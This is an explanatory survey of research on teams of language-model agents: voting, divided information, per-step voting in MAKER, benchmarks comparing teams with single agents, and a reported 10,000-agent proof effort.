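The method beat voting by only one or two problems out of 30 on AIME, but by nearly four on HMMT. Voting was still slightly ahead on the multiple-choice knowledge questions, where there is less reasoning to check or reuse. The method also helped a stronger model, raising Gemini 3 Flash from 37.8% to 59.3% on the visual puzzles of ARC-AGI-2.

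As the steps continued, the average solution's accuracy approached the population's coverage. On the mathematics problems, coverage stayed roughly level, so recursion mostly spread correct answers that were already in the population. On LiveCodeBench, coverage fell by 6% to 8% because some correct programs disappeared before they could spread.

A larger population starts with higher coverage but does not always finish with higher accuracy. Venkatraman and colleagues found that, with ten steps and sets of four, accuracy rose with the number of solutions, then dipped slightly on AIME and the puzzle games at the largest sizes. Buvanesh and colleagues also found that accuracy declined in larger pools. Using their group scores during aggregation reversed the decline and improved accuracy on programming tasks by 11 points.

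## Protocols that divide the work or the information

In all the protocols so far, every agent receives the whole question, so any one of them could in principle answer it alone. A team can also give each agent only part of the input or task. Extra agents can then let the team handle longer inputs or finish sooner, which extra votes cannot do. But one missing or mistaken part can make the final answer wrong.

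### A question that no vote can answer

Suppose three agents each hold a random whole number from 1 to 100 and must find the sum of the three. Agent A holds 14, B holds 27 and C holds 35, so the answer is 76. A knows only that the total is 14 plus two unknown numbers. The most likely sum of two such numbers is 101, which comes up 1% of the time, so A's best guess of 115 has a 1% chance of being right. B and C can do no better. A vote returns one of the three guesses, so it is correct at most 3% of the time. Adding more copies of each agent would provide no information about which guess is right.

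If B and C send their numbers to A in two short messages, A can work out the exact total. These messages contain facts that A could not have obtained by reasoning, whereas agents in an ordinary debate exchange answers to a question that each could already work on.

### How much agents need to communicate

Rizvi-Martel, Bhattamishra and colleagues (2025), in *Benefits and Limitations of Communication in Multi-Agent Reasoning*, worked out how many messages different tasks require. In their model, w agents each receive an equal share of N input items. The running time depends on the longest chain of steps that must happen in order.

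| Task | Example | Longest chain of steps | Messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | Find one entry in a long list | constant | constant |
| State tracking | Is the number of ones in a string of bits even? | about N/w + log w | about w |
| Multi-hop reasoning | Who is the boss of George's friend? (k links) | about k | about k |

For recall, the agent that holds the entry reports it, and the others have nothing to send. For state tracking, 32 agents can divide a string of 1,024 bits into pieces of 32 bits each. Each agent counts its own piece, and the agents then combine their results in pairs over five stages. The longest chain has about 37 steps, compared with 1,024 for a single agent.

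In multi-hop reasoning, each step depends on the result of the one before it. If a question asks for the boss of someone's friend, no agent can look up the boss until the friend has been identified. Adding agents lets the team hold more facts, but it doesn't reduce the number of sequential steps the question requires.

Rizvi-Martel and colleagues also prove that a single agent can carry out any of these protocols with the same total computation, up to a constant factor. Dividing a task can therefore save time or make room for a longer input, but it cannot greatly reduce the total work.

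Another of their results compares communication with voting on the even-or-odd task. If each voter sees the whole string but can reason for only about log N steps, the number of voters needed grows faster than any power of N, whereas N communicating agents solve the task exactly in about log N steps. The result depends on the limit on reasoning, because one agent can solve the task alone if it can reason for N steps.

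Experiments with Llama 3.3 70B mostly followed the theory. As documents grew longer, agents that each read the whole document and then voted became less accurate at finding a fact, while teams that divided the document kept their accuracy. The communicating teams also did better than voting on the even-or-odd task, especially with long strings. Voting sometimes did better on questions with four links. Rizvi-Martel and colleagues suggest that the risk of an error in each exchange outweighed the difficulty of finding facts in a longer text.

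### Teams that have to organize themselves

In those experiments, a fixed program decided who sent what to whom. *SILO-BENCH* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) left these decisions to the agents. The benchmark's 30 tasks divide data among 2 to 100 agents, and every agent must submit the complete answer. Some tasks, such as finding the largest number, only require combining separate results. Others mainly require exchanges between neighbouring agents, as in computing running totals, or among all agents, as in sorting.

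The tests used three open models, DeepSeek-V3.1 (36.9% average success rate), GPT-OSS-120B (16.9%) and Qwen3-Next-80B-A3B (8.2%). The table compares GPT-OSS teams with a single copy of the model that received all the data.

| Team size | Combining results: one agent / team | Neighbours: one agent / team | All-to-all: one agent / team |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 96.7 / 82.0% | 90.0 / 62.0% | 80.0 / 41.0% |
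| 10 | 76.7 / 51.3% | 73.3 / 22.0% | 60.0 / 9.0% |
| 50 | 33.3 / 18.0% | 30.0 / 6.0% | 26.7 / 0.0% |
| 100 | 20.0 / 10.0% | 13.3 / 5.0% | 10.0 / 0.0% |

The single agent's score also decreases down each column because the amount of data grows with the team, so coordination explains only part of the team's decline. The single agent still did better than the team at every size and on every kind of task. The benchmark does not test inputs too long for one agent to read, which are the strongest reason to divide information.

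The agents often chose a pattern of communication that suited the task. When they had to find the largest number, most sent their results to the same agent. On sorting tasks, nearly all of them exchanged messages with nearly all the others.

Liu and colleagues examined about 300 runs to find out why teams still failed. In 37.2% of runs, agents submitted an answer before hearing from enough of the others. In one team of 100, an agent had contacted only 28 agents when it answered 208, but the correct answer was 114. In 29.9% of runs, the agents submitted conflicting answers, and in 28.6%, an agent had received all the data but miscalculated. Some runs had more than one of these problems.

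Liu and colleagues conclude that agents communicate well but fail to combine what they learn. The miscalculations support this, but agents most often failed by answering before they had received enough information. In DeepSeek's teams of 100, each agent sent only about 14 messages on average.

### Voting on every step

A long task can also fail because errors accumulate. If each step is correct 99% of the time, a task of 1,000 steps finishes without an error 0.004% of the time. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, address this with MAKER, a system that gives each step to a separate set of agents and takes a vote before moving on.

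For each step, MAKER keeps sampling answers until one has k more votes than any other. Suppose a step has two possible answers and each sample is correct with probability p. If the correct answer wins in a sequence with j wrong samples, the sequence has j + k correct samples, so its probability is p^(j + k) × (1 − p)^j. Swapping the correct and wrong samples produces a sequence in which the wrong answer wins, with probability p^j × (1 − p)^(j + k).

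The winning sequence is (p/(1 − p))ᵏ times as likely as its mirror image, whatever j is. The correct answer is therefore that many times as likely to win as to lose. One of the two answers eventually gets k votes ahead, so the correct answer wins with probability

1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ).

With p = 0.9 and k = 3, the odds are 9³ = 729 to 1, and the probability is 729/730 ≈ 0.9986. The rule averages 3.7 samples per step, because most steps need only three and close ones need more.

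An error rate of 1 in 730 is still too high for a long task. The table shows the probability of finishing with no errors when p is 0.9 on every step.

| Required lead, k | Average samples per step | 1,000 steps | 10,000 steps | 1,000,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 3 | 3.7 | 25.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 5 | 6.2 | 98.3% | 84.4% | 0.0% |
| 7 | 8.7 | 100.0% | 99.8% | 81.1% |

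Raising the required lead, k, by one vote makes errors about nine times rarer, so a task nine times as long needs a lead only one vote larger. The number of samples per step therefore grows with the logarithm of the task's length, and the total number of samples grows only slightly faster than the length.

### What the steps must be like

These figures assume that the correct answer is the most likely one on every step. The modal ceiling applies to each step separately. If the most likely answer on a step is wrong, raising k makes failure on that step more likely, and one such step is enough to make the whole task fail.

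The steps must also be small. If p is 0.9, a call that carries out ten steps gets all of them right only 35% of the time, and a call that carries out 50 does so only 0.5% of the time. Matching answers then become rare, so a vote needs many more samples. By Meyerson and colleagues' formula, the whole task costs about 2.6 times as much when steps are grouped in tens, and about 175 times as much when they are grouped in fifties. Someone also has to find a way to divide the task so that each agent can work from a short description of the current state.

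Meyerson and colleagues tested MAKER on the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the solver moves a stack of disks between three pegs without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 1,048,575 moves. Each agent received the strategy, the current position and the previous move, and returned the next move and the new position.

MAKER used GPT-4.1-mini because that model had the lowest expected cost of the proprietary models considered, although o3-mini made fewer errors per step. If GPT-4.1-mini's error rate were 1 in 1,000 on every step, requiring a lead of two votes would finish the puzzle without errors 35% of the time, and a lead of three 99.9% of the time. With a required lead of three (k = 3), MAKER completed every move correctly.

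A few steps were much harder than the rest for no obvious reason, and one took 18 rounds of voting. MAKER reduced repeated errors by discarding answers that were badly formatted or longer than 750 tokens. Answers longer than about 700 tokens were wrong about 10% of the time, far more often than shorter ones.

The result is strong evidence that voting can keep a very long procedure accurate, but the puzzle suits the method unusually well. Its steps are nearly uniform, every position has one correct next move under the strategy, and a short program could produce the whole solution. The agents did not have to find the strategy or divide the task themselves. Meyerson and colleagues also tested a version that divides the task, using multiplication of large numbers, and report promising early results.

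### Which tasks gain from a team

Most organized teams divide work that is less uniform. Qian and colleagues (ICLR 2025) built networks of more than 1,000 agents and proposed that performance follows a logistic curve as the number of agents grows, rising slowly, then quickly, then levelling off. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) cites this proposal alongside other work that found no universal pattern.

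Kim and colleagues' experiments suggest that the task matters more than the number of agents. They compared a single agent with four kinds of team, using nine models that included GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5. In the independent team, agents worked separately and a program joined their outputs. In the central team, an orchestrator assigned and checked the work. In the third team, agents debated. The hybrid team combined an orchestrator with direct messages between agents. The table gives success rates averaged over the models.

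| Benchmark | One agent | Best team | Worst team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finance-Agent, financial analysis | 34.9% | 63.1% (central) | about 55% (independent) |
| BrowseComp-Plus, web research | 31.8% | 34.7% (debate) | about 21% (independent) |
| WorkBench, office tasks | 62.9% | 66.4% (debate) | about 56% (independent) |
| Terminal-Bench, command-line tasks | 34.4% | 35.0% (independent) | 27.8% (central) |
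| SWE-bench Verified, software repair | 52.2% | 51.1% (hybrid) | 44.4% (independent) |
| PlanCraft, planning in Minecraft | 56.8% | 34.6% (hybrid) | 17.0% (independent) |

Financial analysis is easy to divide among agents. One can study regulation and news, another company filings and a third business operations, before the orchestrator combines their findings. Crafting an item in Minecraft, by contrast, is a short sequence in which each step depends on the last. A single agent looked up the recipe for a wall, placed the materials and crafted it in three turns. A centrally coordinated team assigned the recipe to one agent and had another check an inventory that every agent could already see.

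The independent team came last on five of the six benchmarks. Its program joined the agents' outputs without comparing them or taking a vote, so this result is not evidence against majority voting.

Coordination also left less room for reasoning. Every system had an average of about 4,800 reasoning tokens per task. A single agent took about 7 turns, which allowed roughly 670 tokens for each. The debating team took 26 turns, at about 180 tokens each, and the hybrid team took 44, at about 110. Kim and colleagues fitted the number of turns T for a team of N agents with

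T = 2.72 × (N + 0.5)^1.724.

By this formula, five agents need about 51 turns and ten need about 157, roughly three times as many, though the figure for ten is an extrapolation. In a separate test with one to nine agents, Gemini 2.0 Flash did best with seven, and debate among copies of Gemini 2.5 Pro did best with fewer.

Kim and colleagues also report that teams tend to do worse than a single agent once the single agent succeeds more than about 45% of the time. This threshold is only a rough guide. Debate helped on WorkBench even though the single agent scored 62.9%, and no team gained much on Terminal-Bench, where the single agent scored only 34.4%. The estimate comes from only six benchmarks, two of which used just 20 tasks per system. When Kim and colleagues allowed for the small number of benchmarks, the statistical interaction behind the threshold was no longer significant.

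### Roles, order and team size

How a team shares its work can matter even when the number of agents stays the same. In *Drop the Hierarchy and Roles*, Dochkina (2026) compared four protocols on invented business tasks, such as planning a security upgrade. A judge model scored the results from 0.25 to 1.

| Protocol | How agents divide the work | 8 agents, GPT-4.1-mini | 16 agents, Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
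|---|---|---|---|
| Sequential | Each reads all earlier contributions and chooses its own role | 0.724 | 0.875 |
| Coordinator | One agent assigns roles to the others | 0.640 | 0.767 |
| Broadcast | All announce their intended roles, then decide | 0.510 | not reported |
| Shared memory | All act at once, seeing only roles from past tasks | 0.503 | not reported |

The sequential protocol also beat the coordinator with DeepSeek v3.2 and GLM-5. Agents that see finished work can fill gaps in it, while agents acting at the same time may duplicate each other's work. The sequential protocol is slower, though, because each agent has to wait for all those before it. The scores depend on the judge model, which may favour longer answers.

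Dochkina tested team size separately from the four-protocol comparison. With GPT-4.1-mini agents in fixed roles, quality was 0.954 with eight agents and 0.949 with 64. With agents that chose their own roles, it was 0.964 with 64 agents and 0.967 with 256. Dochkina describes this as scaling without loss of quality, but the scores were already close to the maximum, so extra agents could hardly raise them. The test with up to 256 agents used only the simplest tasks, and with 256, about 45% of the agents contributed nothing.

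### Fixed teams against one agent

Fu, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Do More Agents Help?*, tested six published team designs with GPT-4.1 on ten benchmarks covering mathematics, reading, programming and other skills. Their framework, BenchAgent, gave every system the same tools and scoring rules. The table gives the average of three runs over 3,302 questions.

| System | Accuracy | Tokens per question |
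|---|---|---|
| EvoAgent, which evolves its agents' prompts | 79.7% | 30,000 |
| One agent | 76.7% | 23,700 |
| ChatEval, discussion between assigned roles | 74.9% | 103,000 |
| LLM-Debate | 74.7% | 33,000 |
| Jarvis, a planner with task executors | 69.3% | 8,700 |
| CAMEL, role-playing agents | 68.6% | 7,700 |
| AutoGen, agents in conversation | 67.9% | 11,600 |

Only EvoAgent beat the single agent, answering about 101 more questions correctly. Of these, 65 came from BBH, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks. Better prompts could explain this gain just as well as teamwork could.

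These averages combine very different results on individual tasks. LLM-Debate raised accuracy on the programming benchmark HumanEval from 85.0% to 94.7% but lowered it on AIME from 48.9% to 27.8%. ChatEval raised accuracy on following detailed instructions from 63.1% to 85.3% but scored only 4.4% on AIME. Fu and colleagues also tracked the answers to 371 grade-school mathematics problems in one ChatEval run. Between the first agent's answer and the final output, 36 answers changed from correct to wrong and six from wrong to correct.

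Jarvis did poorly on the ten benchmarks but best of these systems on GAIA, which requires web searches and work with files. With GPT-4.1, it solved 77 of 165 tasks, while the single agent solved 62. But with Qwen3-32B, the single agent beat all six teams. Each GAIA result comes from one run.

A workflow built with Claude Code, which creates agents as needed, solved 110 of the GAIA tasks with GPT-4.1 and used about a ninth as many tokens as the single agent. Fu and colleagues do not attribute the gain to its use of several agents, because it ran in different software with different limits. But the size of the difference suggests that the surrounding software can matter more than the choice between one agent and a fixed team.

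Other comparisons also favour the single agent. *TeamBench* (2026) gave agents separate roles and enforced them with software permissions. Across 13 models, teams rarely beat single agents on average, and agents assigned to check the work accepted many failed solutions. *Multi-Agent Structure Does Not Beat a Single Frozen Agent* (2026) found no advantage for multiple agents at equal inference cost, using one 7-billion-parameter model for every role.

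*When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) examined token use in teams of agents that build web applications. Tokens per agent were lowest with about eight agents and rose in larger teams, while the total kept growing as agents were added.

### Ten thousand agents and one proof

On September 8, 2026, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem. The computer-checked proof shows that the equations of fluid flow can produce infinite speeds under a smooth outside force. Live Science (2026) reports in *Why would you ruin your career?* that about 10,000 agents found the solution in 88 hours. Credit for the method is disputed. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says OpenAI took it up after hearing of his unpublished work, which OpenAI denies having seen.

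Little is known about how the agents were coordinated. Noah Smith, who introduced an essay on the subject by the writer Ramez Naam, describes agent swarms only as large numbers of agents working in parallel. The agents could have worked independently, with a proof checker picking out one success among thousands of failures. They could also have divided the proof into smaller results and built on those that passed the checker.

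In *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, Naam (2026) argues that larger swarms mainly add speed. They can finish many problems sooner, but their gains on harder problems shrink quickly and may stop altogether. He finds that measured gains are far smaller than those assumed in models of an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems rapidly improve themselves. He therefore doubts that even billions of copies of today's models would make repeated breakthroughs on the hardest problems. Naam also says that the data are limited and that better ways of dividing problems could change this conclusion.

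The Navier–Stokes solution does not settle the argument, because there is no result from one agent or a smaller team to compare it with. It does show that speed and the ability to solve hard problems are difficult to separate in practice. If all 10,000 agents worked throughout, they did 880,000 agent-hours of work, which would take a single agent about 100 years. Smith replied to Naam that diminishing returns from swarms may not matter much while the underlying models keep improving steadily.
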